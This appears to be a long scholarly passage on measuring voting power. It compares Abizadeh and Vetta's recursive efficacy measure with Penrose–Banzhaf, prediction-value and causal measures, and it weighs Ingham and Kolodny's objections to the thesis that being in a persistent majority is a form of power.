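B is on the losing side in the other five divisions. B's scores add up to 53/6, and dividing by the 16 possible divisions gives B a power of 53/96, or about 0.55. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure counts only the six divisions in which B is decisive, which gives 3/8. C has one vote fewer than B but the same power by either measure, because each of them can complete a majority with A, and both are needed if A votes no.

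In large electorates, the recursive measure behaves very differently from the chance of casting a decisive vote. Under simple majority with an odd number of voters, each of the *m* winners scores *q*/*m*, so the scores always add up to *q*. The average over all voters is *q* divided by the size of the electorate, which is slightly more than one half however people vote and however well anyone can predict it. In an electorate of 3,000,001, the average expected efficacy is about 0.5 in both a dead heat and a landslide. A forecast can change which voters have more efficacy, but not the total. In the white supremacy plebiscite, each white voter's efficacy is 0.75 and each black voter's is 0, which is the kind of gap behind Abizadeh's claim that there is power in numbers.

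### Testing the measure against postulates

People who design measures of voting power usually check them against postulates, which are conditions that any sensible measure ought to meet. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that the recursive measure satisfies six sets of these:

- *Iso-invariance.* Voters who occupy the same position in two rules with the same structure have the same power.
- *Dummy.* A voter has no power if and only if that voter is never decisive in any possible division, and adding such a voter changes nobody else's power.
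- *Dominance.* If one voter can replace another in every winning group, the first has at least as much power as the second.
- *Donation.* Voters do not gain power by giving their votes away.
- *Minimum-power bloc.* A bloc has at least as much power as its strongest member had alone.
- *Quarrel.* Two voters do not gain power by falling out and refusing to cooperate.

The dummy postulate keeps the measure from crediting everyone who wins. In the council with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the party with 30 percent is often on the winning side, but no sequence of switches makes it decisive, so its score is 0.

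*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) proposes five postulates about voters with a veto. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four of them, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, and the recursive measure fails none. When three people can pass a proposal only unanimously, each is decisive in two of the eight possible divisions, so the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives each 1/4. Yet the three together control every outcome, and each can block any proposal alone, so it seems reasonable that each should have at least a third of a dictator's score of 1. If they form a bloc, the bloc is a dictator and scores 1, more than its members' combined 3/4. Abizadeh and Vetta find this increase implausible when every member already had a veto, because a second veto adds nothing and joining a bloc takes away each member's freedom to vote separately. The recursive measure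 gives each person 5/12, which is above a third, and their total of 5/4 is above the bloc's score.

The Shapley–Shubik index handles this case, but it fails when a bloc combines a voter who has a veto with others who do not. It also fails when a new voter with a veto joins a body and the rule otherwise stays the same. The addition should not change the existing voters' relative power to pass proposals, but on this index it can.

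Abizadeh and Vetta chose these postulates themselves, and they rejected or reworded older ones. Felsenthal and Machover had proposed that a voter with a veto should have a share of the body's total power equal to at least one divided by the size of the smallest group that can pass a proposal. The Shapley–Shubik index satisfies this condition, but the recursive measure violates it. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that the condition describes what a vote is worth to an outsider who wants to bribe the cheapest winning group, rather than the voter's power. They also changed Felsenthal and Machover's condition on adding a veto so that it treats the power to pass proposals and the power to defeat them separately. The recursive measure needs this distinction because it can give a voter different amounts of each. In the example above, B gets 0.26 from voting yes and 0.29 from voting no, whereas the Penrose–Banzhaf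 measure always splits a voter's score equally between the two.

Their reasons are good, but a measure's perfect record is less impressive when its designers also decided which tests were fair. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, had already suggested using measures and postulates to test each other. If a measure violates a postulate, the measure may be wrong, or the postulate may not be a requirement on power.

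Abizadeh and Vetta think a measure must first capture what voting power means, and that the postulates then serve to eliminate candidates. They don't claim that such tests can single out the right measure. Doubling every score would leave all the veto postulates satisfied, so more than one set of numbers can pass them. The 2024 version of their main paper adds an axiomatic characterisation, a set of axioms that only the recursive measure satisfies. The causal argument is still needed, because the Penrose–Banzhaf measure must violate at least one of these axioms, and someone who believes that only decisive votes show power can reject that one.

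### A share in causing the outcome, or power over it

Even if each vote in a 3–0 decision is a cause, nothing so far shows that each one's share should be 2/3. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern give a different number in *Responsibility and blame*. They find the smallest number of changes to other votes, *N*, that would make a voter's vote decisive, and set that voter's degree of responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1).

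| Vote | Recursive measure, each winner | Degree of responsibility, each winner |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 11–0 | 6/11 | 1/6 |
| 1,001–0 | 501/1,001 | 1/501 |

Both scales give a decisive voter a score of 1 and a redundant voter a lower score, which falls further as the majority grows. But as a unanimous electorate grows, the score on one scale falls towards one half and on the other towards zero. Ingham and Kolodny, who grant partial efficacy only for the sake of argument, at one point score a 3–0 vote at 1/3. Their result about minorities holds for any scores that are above zero and fall as the majority grows.

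There is a case for the recursive figure when votes are equal, because it matches the share of just-large-enough groups that include a given voter. In an 11–0 vote, 462 groups of six could have carried the proposal alone, and each voter belongs to 252 of them, or 6/11. Each of the three assassins belongs to two of the three sufficient pairs, which matches the score of 2/3. With unequal votes, the share and the recursive figure can differ. When all four members of the weighted body vote yes, B belongs to two of the three smallest winning groups, but B's efficacy is 5/8.

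*What caused what?* (2017) rejects this way of counting. In its theory, an event can have at most one actual cause. If six of eleven voters carry a proposal, the cause is the set of six votes, because only the set is both necessary and sufficient. In an 11–0 vote, treating every group of six as a cause would make each voter part of 252 causes, which the paper says multiplies causal power unnecessarily. If this is right, the votes caused the outcome, but there are no individual shares to measure.

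Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, also considers groups but still gives each person a score. Beisbart proposes a series of measures, starting with a voter's chance of being decisive alone and extending to how far the voter can join groups that make a difference. In a 3–0 vote, no individual could have changed the result, but any pair could have, and each voter belongs to two such pairs. Counting such pairs gives credit for redundant votes while still treating power as the ability to change the result. Beisbart thinks this approach is especially suitable when votes are correlated, where the chance of being decisive alone is often very low.

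The other disputed step is the inference from helping to cause an outcome to having power over it. Chockler and Halpern's scale shows that a score for redundant votes need not measure power. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the scale broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. It also describes a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman, unknown to the others, has a live bullet. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of *blame* of 1/10, which is the responsibility each could expect to have before knowing who held the bullet. Expected efficacy is also calculated by weighting a score for each possible case by its probability, so we cannot tell from its mathematical form whether it measures power or blame.

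The two scales give different results for voters who can never be decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a person with 1,000 votes and another with 1, who both vote for the winner. If the first person can split the 1,000 votes, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change by the first could produce a tie among the other votes. The recursive measure treats each person's votes as a unit and gives the second person 0, which is clearly closer to what people mean by power.

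Abizadeh accepts that causing something is not enough for power. In an example from the 2025 article, a man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery but exercised no power. Abizadeh therefore adds three conditions: the agent must favour the outcome, it must come about through the agent's intentional action, and favouring it must help to explain why the agent acted. A citizen who votes for a proposal to get it passed meets all three if it passes. Abizadeh says this citizen has "power-with" others, a kind of power that no member of the group needs to be able to exercise alone.

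Barry and Dowding would call the same citizen lucky. In a 3–0 vote, the recursive measure counts two thirds of what Barry calls luck as efficacy. Abizadeh's three conditions do not answer the underlying objection that the citizen could not have changed the result. The same objection applies to the assassins, because if any one of them had stopped pushing, the car would still have gone over the cliff. Our readiness to call all three of them killers shows that they share the guilt, and Abizadeh acknowledges that the examples draw on moral judgments, because moral responsibility so often depends on causal responsibility. It is much less obvious that any of the three had power over whether the victim lived.

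The measure is one-sided in the same way. If four people on a board of five are certain to vote yes, the fifth has an efficacy of 3/5 if they vote yes and 0 if they vote no, even though the proposal passes either way. This is a reasonable account of who took part in bringing about the decision, but as a measure of individual influence, it credits the fifth member with influence they did not have.

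Abizadeh can reply that a member who votes yes while hoping the proposal fails does not have power in the relevant sense, because the outcome is unwelcome. On this view, power depends on whether a person would get an outcome if they favoured it. Whether the fifth member has power therefore depends on what the other four would do if that member sincerely wanted the proposal to pass, or to fail.

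## Predicting an outcome and affecting it

A voting record shows how often members vote alike, but not what the others would have done if one member had wanted a different outcome. Several researchers have tried to build a measure of influence from how often members agree. They were responding to a puzzle that Moshé Machover, Felsenthal's co-author, set out in *Discussion topic* (2007), using an example that Beisbart credits to G. Wilmers.

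Suppose five people decide by majority, votes of 3–2 and 2–3 never occur, and the other 12 divisions are equally likely. Two of these are unanimous, and in the other ten one person disagrees with the other four. One changed vote can reverse only a 3–2 or 2–3 result, so nobody is ever decisive. Machover thought it "absurd" to conclude that none of the five has any influence over the outcome.

Other earlier measures do not solve the problem. Each of the five voters is on the winning side in 10 of 12 divisions, but Machover rejects success as a measure of influence, because a voter who had no power under the rule but happened to share a dictator's tastes would succeed as often as the dictator. The recursive measure gives each voter 3/5, but it would give five interchangeable voters the same score under any forecast.

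Machover also explains why the chance of being decisive works well for a voter who acts independently of the others:

chance that the proposal passes = (chance that the voter is decisive × chance that the voter votes yes) + chance that the others pass it without the voter

If the voter's chance of voting yes rises by ten percentage points, the proposal's chance of passing rises by ten points times the voter's chance of being decisive. This holds only if the other votes stay as they were. When votes are correlated, a change in one voter's leanings may accompany a change in everyone else's. Machover suspected that the usual concept of power was "too individualistic" for such cases.

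### Changing the result together

Beisbart first proposed a series of group-based measures in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes* (2007), as a reply to that suggestion. A voter's power of rank *k* is the probability that the voter belongs to some group of *k* people who could have changed the outcome by voting differently.

In Machover's example, any two of the four winners in a 4–1 vote could have reversed it. The lone dissenter would have had to win over two of them, making a group of three. Reversing a unanimous vote also takes three people. Each voter therefore has a power of 0 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 2 and 1 at rank 3.

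Beisbart compares this to buying a house. Someone who cannot afford the house alone, but has many friends who could each share the cost, has some say in what happens to it. The comparison works only if the friends are willing. Beisbart's measure lets a voter choose partners and control their votes, so it counts how many people would have been needed to change the outcome but ignores whether they would have cooperated. Beisbart sees this as an advantage, because causal information is hard to obtain and leaving it out keeps the focus on power that comes from the voting rule.

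A series of numbers can also fail to rank the members. Suppose the members of a body have 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 5 to pass. On 1 percent of proposals, the member with 3 votes and the same two members with 1 vote each say yes, and the proposal just passes. On the rest, everyone says no. Each of those two small members is decisive 1 percent of the time, and the member with 2 votes never is. Yet at rank 2 the member with 2 votes scores 1, because that member could always change the result with some partner, while the two small members still score 0.01.

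Beisbart's measure distinguishes white voters from black voters in the white supremacy plebiscite, but only slightly. A white voter could have defeated the proposal as one of 500,001 white voters switching to no. A black voter would have needed the same number of white voters to switch, which makes a group of 500,002. The difference can never be more than one person, because adding any other voter to a group of *k* people who could have changed an outcome gives a group of *k* + 1 who could also have changed it. That difference seems too small to explain the black voters' complaint.

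### The prediction value

Koster, Kurz and colleagues (2013), in *The Prediction Value*, take a different approach. They ask how much someone's forecast of the outcome should change on learning how one person votes:

prediction value = chance that the proposal passes if the person votes yes − chance that it passes if the person votes no

In Machover's example, six divisions are possible if a given voter says yes: that voter alone in favour, that voter and three of the other four in favour (four ways), and all five in favour. The proposal passes in five of the six. If the voter says no, it passes in one of six. The prediction value is 5/6 − 1/6, or 2/3.

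To see how this relates to decisiveness, note that a proposal can pass with a person's support in two ways. Either the others had enough votes anyway, or the person was decisive. Without the person's support, it passes only if the others have enough votes. So the prediction value is the sum of two parts:

- the chance that the person is decisive, given that they vote yes;
- the chance that the others have enough votes without the person, given that the person votes yes, minus the same chance given that the person votes no.

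If the person's vote is independent of the others, the second part is zero, because learning that vote gives no information about the rest. The first part is then the chance of being decisive, so the two measures agree. If votes are correlated, the second part remains, and in Machover's example it accounts for the whole 2/3.

The probabilist Geoffrey Grimmett works out how far apart the measures can be in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* (2018). Grimmett's formulas give these results for an electorate of 3,000,001 that decides by majority:

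| Each voter's probability of voting yes | Chance of being decisive | Prediction value |
|---|---|---|
| always 1/2 | 1 in 2,170 | 1 in 2,170 |
| the same for all, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1 in 3,000,001 | about 1/2 |
| the same for all, and either 1/3 or 2/3 | about 1 in 10⁷⁶⁷³² | about 1/3 |

Grimmett also proves a result that explains the pattern. If every division is as likely as the one with all the votes reversed, then under majority rule the average prediction value equals the expected winning margin divided by the number of voters. In Machover's example, the average margin is 3⅓ votes out of 5, which again gives 2/3. Landslides therefore raise the average prediction value, although no voter is decisive in a landslide.

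Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting Power: An Information Theory Approach*, draw a similar distinction in terms of uncertainty. A voter's "control" is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains after everyone else has voted. A voter's "informativeness" is the average amount by which learning that voter's vote alone reduces the uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In Machover's example, the uncertainty before anyone votes is 1 bit. Once four people have voted, the result is settled, so each voter's control is 0. Learning a single vote reduces the uncertainty to 0.65 bits, so each voter's informativeness is 0.35 bits.

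Control and informativeness differ from the measures they resemble. Control depends on how predictable the voter is as well as on how the others split. A judge who is certain to vote yes whenever the rest of the bench is tied is decisive but has no control, because no uncertainty remains after the others have voted. Informativeness cannot be negative, so a person who reliably wins and a person who reliably loses get the same score.

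### Eleven parties in the Dutch parliament

Koster and colleagues calculated prediction values for the Dutch parliament from 2,720 plenary votes between 2008 and 2010 in which each party voted as a bloc. The parliament decided by simple majority, and the CDA, the PvdA and the CU governed together with 80 of the 150 seats. The last column of the table is the prediction value minus the chance that a party is decisive when it votes yes. This difference is the part of the prediction value that comes from what a party's vote indicates about how the others vote.

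| Party | Seats | Penrose–Banzhaf score | Chance of being decisive, given a yes | Prediction value | Part due to information about the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 41 | 0.597 | 0.665 | 0.782 | 0.117 |
| GL | 7 | 0.089 | 0.051 | 0.468 | 0.417 |
| PVV | 9 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.369 | 0.295 |
| PvdA | 33 | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.330 | 0.047 |
| CU | 6 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.318 | 0.278 |
| VVD | 21 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.278 | 0.068 |
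| D66 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| SP | 25 | 0.306 | 0.235 | 0.217 | −0.018 |
| Verdonk | 1 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| SGP | 2 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.182 | 0.178 |
| PvdD | 2 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.019 |

The CDA comes first on every measure. GL, an opposition party with seven seats, has the second-highest prediction value, ahead of a governing party with 33. GL's own votes were rarely decisive, and about nine tenths of its score comes from the last column. GL agreed with the CDA more closely than any other party did, so its vote was a good clue to how the CDA would vote, and the CDA was decisive about two thirds of the time. The figures give no evidence that GL influenced the CDA.

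The SP and Verdonk have the same prediction value because they voted the same way all 2,720 times. The SP was a left-wing party with 25 seats and Verdonk a right-wing group with one, and Koster and colleagues presume that they had different reasons for their votes. Their perfect agreement is surprising enough to warrant checking the records for an error. If the agreement is genuine, an observer could learn exactly as much from Verdonk's vote as from the SP's, even though the SP was decisive in nearly a quarter of the times it voted yes and Verdonk in about one in a thousand.

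The figures also pool votes on every subject and weight them equally. A party whose position predicted the results on farming but not on defence would get one middling score covering both.

### Leaders, followers and contrarians

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, had earlier studied the same quantity under the name "effect". They asked when a majority reliably chooses the better of two candidates if the voters are not independent. Suppose each voter picks the better candidate with probability 0.6. If no voter's effect is above 0.01, their theorem implies that the better candidate loses at most 2.4 percent of the time. If everyone always votes alike, each voter's effect is 1, and the majority is no more reliable than a single voter. A voter's chance of being decisive would not show this problem, because it is zero when three or more voters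 always vote alike.

The reason the votes agree doesn't matter for predicting the outcome, but it matters a great deal for influence. Häggström and colleagues describe an observer who sits on a committee without a vote and usually persuades the members. The observer has a large effect and, in the ordinary sense, influence. They also describe a voter whose vote can never matter and who always backs the favourite in the polls. This voter also has a large effect, but no influence. They conclude that the uncertainty about whether an effect is an influence "is genuine".

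Negative scores have the same ambiguity. Someone who always votes for the underdog in the polls gets a negative score because the side they support usually loses, not because their vote causes the loss. A committee member who annoys the others so much that they vote the opposite way also gets a negative score. This member does change results, but not in the intended direction.

Koster and colleagues accept that the prediction value does not separate correlation from causation. They imagine a person without a vote whose view always matches that of a unanimous committee. The members may follow that person as a guru, everyone may follow somebody else, or a debate may bring them all to the same view. The person's prediction value is 1 in each case. They suggest this is more a feature than a flaw, because the person's final position predicts the result perfectly however the agreement came about.

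They build this into the axioms from which they derive the measure. One axiom gives a score of 1 to a person who has no vote but always agrees with a dictator. Abizadeh and Vetta's dummy postulate gives a score of 0 to anyone whose vote can never be decisive. No measure can satisfy both, but there is no real contradiction, because the first axiom is about information and the second is about power. In the final version of the paper, Koster and colleagues (2016) say that a voter in Machover's example may lack voting power "in the traditional sense" even though the vote is still valuable information to investors or speculators.

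### Adding causes to the forecast

Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, propose a measure that does depend on why people vote alike. It requires a causal model, which specifies whose vote affects whose and which votes have a common cause. For a person who has voted no, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Work out from the no vote how likely each state of affairs is among the things that the vote did not cause, such as earlier votes and shared opinions.
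2. Change the vote to yes and leave all those things as they were. This excludes backtracking counterfactuals, in which earlier events would have been different too.
3. Let anyone whose vote depends on this one respond, and find the new chance that the proposal passes.
4. Subtract the chance that it passes given the original no.

They do the same calculation for a switch from yes to no, then average the two changes, weighted by how often the person votes each way. They compare the result to the average effect of a medical treatment. Patients who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't, so comparing survival rates in the two groups can mislead. Measuring the effect requires estimating how the same patients would have done with the opposite choice.

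In one of their examples, three people decide by majority, and each votes yes half the time. A and B agree nine times out of ten, while C votes independently. B could be copying A, or A and B could have similar opinions without either affecting the other. Every combination of votes has the same probability under both explanations.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
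| Prediction value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Causal measure if B copies A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Causal measure if A and B have similar opinions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If B copies A, the prediction value measures A's influence correctly but overstates B's. If A and B merely think alike, it overstates the influence of both, and the chance of being decisive is correct for everyone. No amount of data on the three people's votes could show which row to use, because both explanations predict the same votes.

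The causal measure also distinguishes the two people with negative scores. If A's colleagues always vote against A out of dislike, A scores −1, because a yes vote from A would defeat a proposal that would otherwise have passed. A person who backs underdogs without affecting anyone else's vote cannot score below zero.

Bovens and Beisbart apply their measure to Machover's example by assuming a chain in which the first voter affects the other four, the second affects the remaining three, and so on. The voters then score 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0. The 1/4 depends on how one assigns probabilities to divisions that never occur, and could be anything from 0 to 1/3. Reversing the chain would reverse the scores and fit the probabilities just as well. If the five voters only responded alike to the same proposals, changing one vote would not change the others, and every score would be 0.

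That last possibility weakens Machover's claim that a score of zero is absurd. If one of the five leads the rest, that person clearly has influence, but the five do not have equal influence. If all five respond separately to the same evidence, it is reasonable to say that no single vote made a difference. The example seems absurd mainly because it leaves out why the votes agree, and readers can easily imagine the five persuading one another.

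In the 2007 slides *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*, Kaniovski defends assigning zero voting power in a simpler case where three voters always agree. Such voters "may have power, but they have no voting power". On this view, persuasion and authority are separate from the power of the vote itself, although they can change a person's chances of being decisive. Bovens and Beisbart reply that a voter's influence, in its natural meaning, depends on both the voting rule and the social processes that produce the votes. They concede that opinion leaders usually influence others before a private ballot, and suggest measuring the effect of intending to vote one way instead of the effect of the vote.

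The disagreement is partly about what "influence" means, and it does little harm if people say which kind they mean. Finding the causes is harder. Bovens and Beisbart suggest looking at who votes first, or changing one person's vote and seeing whether others follow, which is roughly what experiments on persuasion do. Without such evidence, an observer can still use a prediction value to decide how to bet, and a voter can use the chance of being decisive to judge what switching their vote would achieve if nobody else reacted.

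These measures can differ greatly for members of minorities. In the plebiscite, the prediction value has no clear meaning, because it compares a white voter who votes yes with one who votes no, and no white voter ever votes no. Koster and colleagues' formula sets the missing term to zero, which gives each white voter a value of 1 and each black voter −1. If the ballot asked instead whether to *end* white supremacy, every vote would be reversed, the proposal would always fail, and the same formula would give everyone 0.

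Where votes are less predictable, the prediction value gives more sensible results but adds no information beyond the record of wins and losses. Grimmett notes that for anyone who votes yes half the time, it equals twice the chance of success, minus one. A member of a structural minority who votes this way and wins four votes in ten therefore scores −0.2, whether that member's vote is decisive in every win or in none.

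## Whether having numbers on one's side is a form of power

Koster and colleagues treated a tendency to vote with the winners as information about the result, whereas Abizadeh treats it as power. According to the power-of-numbers thesis, a voter gains power from being among people who are disposed to act as that voter does. In the statement that Ingham and Kolodny quote, a voter has more power over decisions if, over many issues and a long time, a majority would also support whatever that voter supports. Such a voter has more power than one without this majority, "even if he exercises no power over the persistent majority".

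The thesis that having numbers on one's side is a form of power is central to Abizadeh's case against strict majority rule. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* starts from the premise that democracy is committed to political equality, which majority rule with equal votes satisfies formally. But if each member of a lasting majority has extra power, equal votes don't give people equal power, and equality may require arrangements such as federalism to compensate the minority. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* gives black Americans and French-speaking Canadians as examples of permanent minorities.

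Abizadeh claims that each white voter in the plebiscite has more power than each black voter, so the inequality has to hold between individuals, not just between groups.

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that members of a minority will not lose every time if referendums on single questions are frequent, because they have many identities besides the one that puts them in the minority. That may be right, but a group only has to lose more often than not to be a structural minority. Winning on pensions would also be little comfort to the black voters if they lost every vote on race.

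In Abizadeh's wider theory, a person's power can depend on other people's help. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) defines social power as a person's capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. This differs from a tradition, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, that identifies social power with the ability to overcome resistance. The assistance in Abizadeh's definition can come through joint action or through coordination, whether strategic or not. Members of a persistent majority who simply vote as they prefer seem to be coordinating non-strategically.

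Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition counts every power to act as social power. It seems to cover even a hermit's ability to light a fire, which needs nobody's help and meets nobody's resistance. Kolodny keeps the partners who assist but replaces those who resist with "patients", the people whom the outcome affects. This suits the plebiscite better, because the black voters' complaint is about what the law does to them, however little they can do to resist it. But both definitions start from a capacity to bring something about with other people's help, and they leave open whether a white voter whose preferences changed would still have that help.

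### Changing one vote and leaving the rest alone

In the plebiscite, the recursive measure gives each white voter a score of 0.75 and each black voter a score of 0. These scores reflect how people will actually vote. But power depends on what people can do, whether or not they do it, so a fair comparison has to cover both ways each person could vote.

A white voter who switched to no would have an efficacy of 0. If one black voter switched to yes, that voter would join a winning side of 2,000,002 and have an efficacy of 0.75, less than a millionth below a white voter's. The figures would be the same if this black voter had also come to favour the measure and nobody else had changed, which answers a possible objection from Abizadeh that helping to pass a law one hates is not an exercise of power.

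The near-equality depends on assuming that the other 3,000,000 people vote as they were going to anyway. Defenders of the power-of-numbers thesis have to reject that assumption, and Ingham and Kolodny consider several ways of doing so.

Although the white voters always vote alike, it doesn't follow that if one of them voted no, the rest would too. Suppose two newspapers are both certain to report a scandal when it breaks. If one had held the story back, the other would still have printed it. Their reports coincide because both papers respond to the same events, and neither depends on the other.

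The other white voters might change their votes if they followed the one who switched. But that would be influence over the majority, which a voter does not need according to the thesis. Ingham and Kolodny exclude this possibility by supposing that everyone votes secretly and at the same time.

White and black people vote in opposite ways because their society affects them in opposite ways. Someone might therefore argue that a white voter would vote no only if those social causes had turned white people in general against the measure, in which case it would have failed. They might also argue that a black voter would vote yes only if the same causes had made black people favour the measure and white people oppose it, so the black voter would still lose. Both arguments rely on backtracking counterfactuals, in which the past changes as well as the vote.

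| One voter's choice | Efficacy if all other votes stay the same | Efficacy if the earlier causes change too |
|---|---|---|
| White voter votes yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| White voter votes no | 0 | 0.75 |
| Black voter votes yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| Black voter votes no | 0 | 0 |

Only the calculation with backtracking gives the white voter noticeably more power, and even that one may not. Perhaps the most realistic way for a white voter to end up voting no is through regular conversations about racial justice with a colleague, which change only that voter's mind. The measure would still pass, as it would if a thousand other white voters changed their minds in a similar way. Ingham and Kolodny add that the black voters' complaint does not seem to depend on which of these imagined histories is closest to the truth, although the power-of-numbers thesis does.

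### Praying for rain

Ingham and Kolodny's main objection is that backtracking gives wrong answers about what people have the power to do. They describe a man in southern California, Jones, who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when he sees rain forecast in the newspaper. It usually rains after he prays and seldom rains when he doesn't. With backtracking, we would reason that if Jones had not prayed, the forecast would not have been for rain, and so it would probably have stayed dry. By this reasoning, he would have power over the weather. If we instead hold the forecast fixed, his prayers make no difference.

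Ingham and Kolodny's example of a union ballot is closer to the plebiscite. A boss threatens to fire anyone who votes to unionise. Each worker knows they will lose their job if they vote for the union and the proposal fails, so nobody votes for it. With backtracking, one could say that if a given worker had voted for the union, the boss would never have made the threat, so the others would have voted for it too and it would have passed. Each worker would then have the power to bring in the union with the others' help. Ingham and Kolodny call that claim "a cruel joke in the mouth of the boss", though they accept that the workers have this power as a group.

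The union ballot is harder for Abizadeh to dismiss than the prayers. As in the plebiscite, everyone votes alike because of a common cause, and backtracking removes that cause. How long a cause has been at work makes no difference to what one voter could achieve on the day of the vote, so it doesn't help to reply that a threat is a temporary interference while race shapes people's lives for generations.

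Abizadeh applies the thesis only to minorities defined by social position, such as language, race or class. Abizadeh argues that if we defined a minority by its opinions, a member imagined with different opinions would no longer belong to it. Ingham and Kolodny answer that we can pick out an actual person who always loses and ask what would happen if that person voted differently.

They also argue that backtracking would extend the thesis to groups that Abizadeh wants to leave out. Suppose a million people always vote as the Bolshevik leaders advise, and 2,000,001 others always vote the opposite way. If a follower who was going to vote yes had voted no, this could only be because the leaders had advised it, and then the opponents would all have voted yes and won. The follower is therefore as badly off as a black voter in the plebiscite and has the same claim to compensation, a result that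 Abizadeh regards as absurd. Even a temporary majority would count. If a singer's fans are a majority for one day and will vote for whatever the singer decides, each fan has more power that day than each person who isn't a fan.

### Averaging over circumstances

A measure of voting power can reasonably ignore the circumstances of a particular vote, as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure does. Another measure might take account of only the voting rule and people's positions in society. Ingham and Kolodny think that ignoring circumstances is different from imagining them changed, so such a measure does not require us to ask what the circumstances would probably have been if a particular person had voted yes.

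To avoid the confusion, they propose averaging the efficacy of either vote over the circumstances a voter might face, weighting each circumstance by its probability. The voting rule and the social structure stay the same in all the circumstances, and the efficacy in each one is calculated with everyone else's vote held fixed.

Suppose the plebiscite is equally likely to ask whether to keep white supremacy or whether to end it. If the question is whether to keep it, all the white voters vote yes, and a yes vote has an efficacy of about 0.75 whoever casts it, while a no vote has none. If the question is whether to end it, the scores are reversed. Averaged over both questions, a yes and a no each score about 0.375 for both black and white voters. With backtracking, either vote would score 0.75 for a white voter and 0 for a black voter. Neither method depends on which question is actually on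 the ballot, but the results differ because backtracking infers the question from the imagined vote.

We can judge ordinary abilities by averaging too. Ingham and Kolodny describe an American football coach who decides against a field goal because the wind is too strong for the kicker. Critics could use backtracking to argue that the kicker had the power to score, because the coach would have ordered the kick only in a light wind. To assess the kicker sensibly, we would consider how a kick would turn out on windy days and on calm ones, and average the results. In the same way, if having numbers on one's side gives a voter no extra power in any particular circumstance, it gives none on average.

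### Power without action

Abizadeh's *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, published in December 2025, gives a broader account of power that suggests another way to defend the power-of-numbers thesis. It does not cite or discuss Ingham and Kolodny's article, though Abizadeh thanks both of them for comments on drafts and credits Kolodny with one of the examples.

Abizadeh disputes Barry and Dowding's view that people who get what they want without acting are merely lucky. He gives the example of an old mafia boss who is bedridden and can no longer punish his henchmen. They are so used to guessing and carrying out his wishes that they cannot imagine doing anything else. The boss gives no orders, yet his preferences help to cause what happens. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power, meaning power to obtain outcomes other than through one's intentional actions. It is structural if a person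 has it because of their position in a social structure.

Abizadeh also argues that people can exercise power over an outcome without causing it. If an assassin gives a victim a fatal poison and a rival shoots the victim dead before it takes effect, the poison does not cause the death, but the poisoner has already ensured that the victim will die.

Abizadeh accepts both elicitory power and power without causation, and sees no reason to deny that the two can be combined. The main example is a small-business owner who wants low taxes but cannot move away because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of other small-business owners in the same place could move, and would if taxes rose. The government knows this and keeps taxes low. Neither the immobile owner's preferences nor any fear of how this owner might react helps cause that policy.

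According to Abizadeh, the immobile owner still has power over taxes, because the policy would change if the owner's preferences did. Suppose profits start to depend on an educated workforce, which the state can provide only by raising taxes. All the small owners now prefer higher taxes, and the government raises taxes to keep the mobile owners from leaving. The immobile owner gets the new policy just as reliably as the old one.

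Abizadeh contrasts this with someone who gets clean water all their life from a system that needs no maintenance. That person always gets the water they want, but the pipes would still carry water if they wanted clean kombucha instead, so they benefit without having power. Similarly, a neighbour who happens to splash water on your parched garden does you a favour, but you have power over the watering only if it would respond in some way to your preferences.

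Abizadeh applies the same test to voting, asking whether a person would get an outcome if they favoured it. The white voters seem to pass, since they would get a different law if their interests changed so that they all favoured it. The black voters would not get the law they favoured.

### Changing one person's preferences or a whole group's

Whether the immobile owner passes this test depends on how we imagine the owner's preferences changing. In Abizadeh's story, a change in the economy gives every small owner a new reason to favour higher taxes. Abizadeh says that the immobile owner's preferences vary with those of the mobile owners because they all have similar positions in the economic structure. Suppose instead that the immobile owner alone reads about early education and comes to favour higher taxes. The other owners still want low taxes, the government still fears losing them, and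 taxes stay low. The policy varies with this owner's preferences only if we also change the conditions that produced them, which is the same backtracking as before, applied to a preference instead of a vote.

Abizadeh's earlier examples do not have this problem. If the old mafia boss alone wanted something different, his henchmen would do something different. If the rival assassin had missed, the poison would have killed the victim. The immobile owner's wishes do not affect what anyone does, and would not even if the mobile owners stopped caring about taxes. One can therefore accept that power is possible without action and without causation, and still deny that this owner has it.

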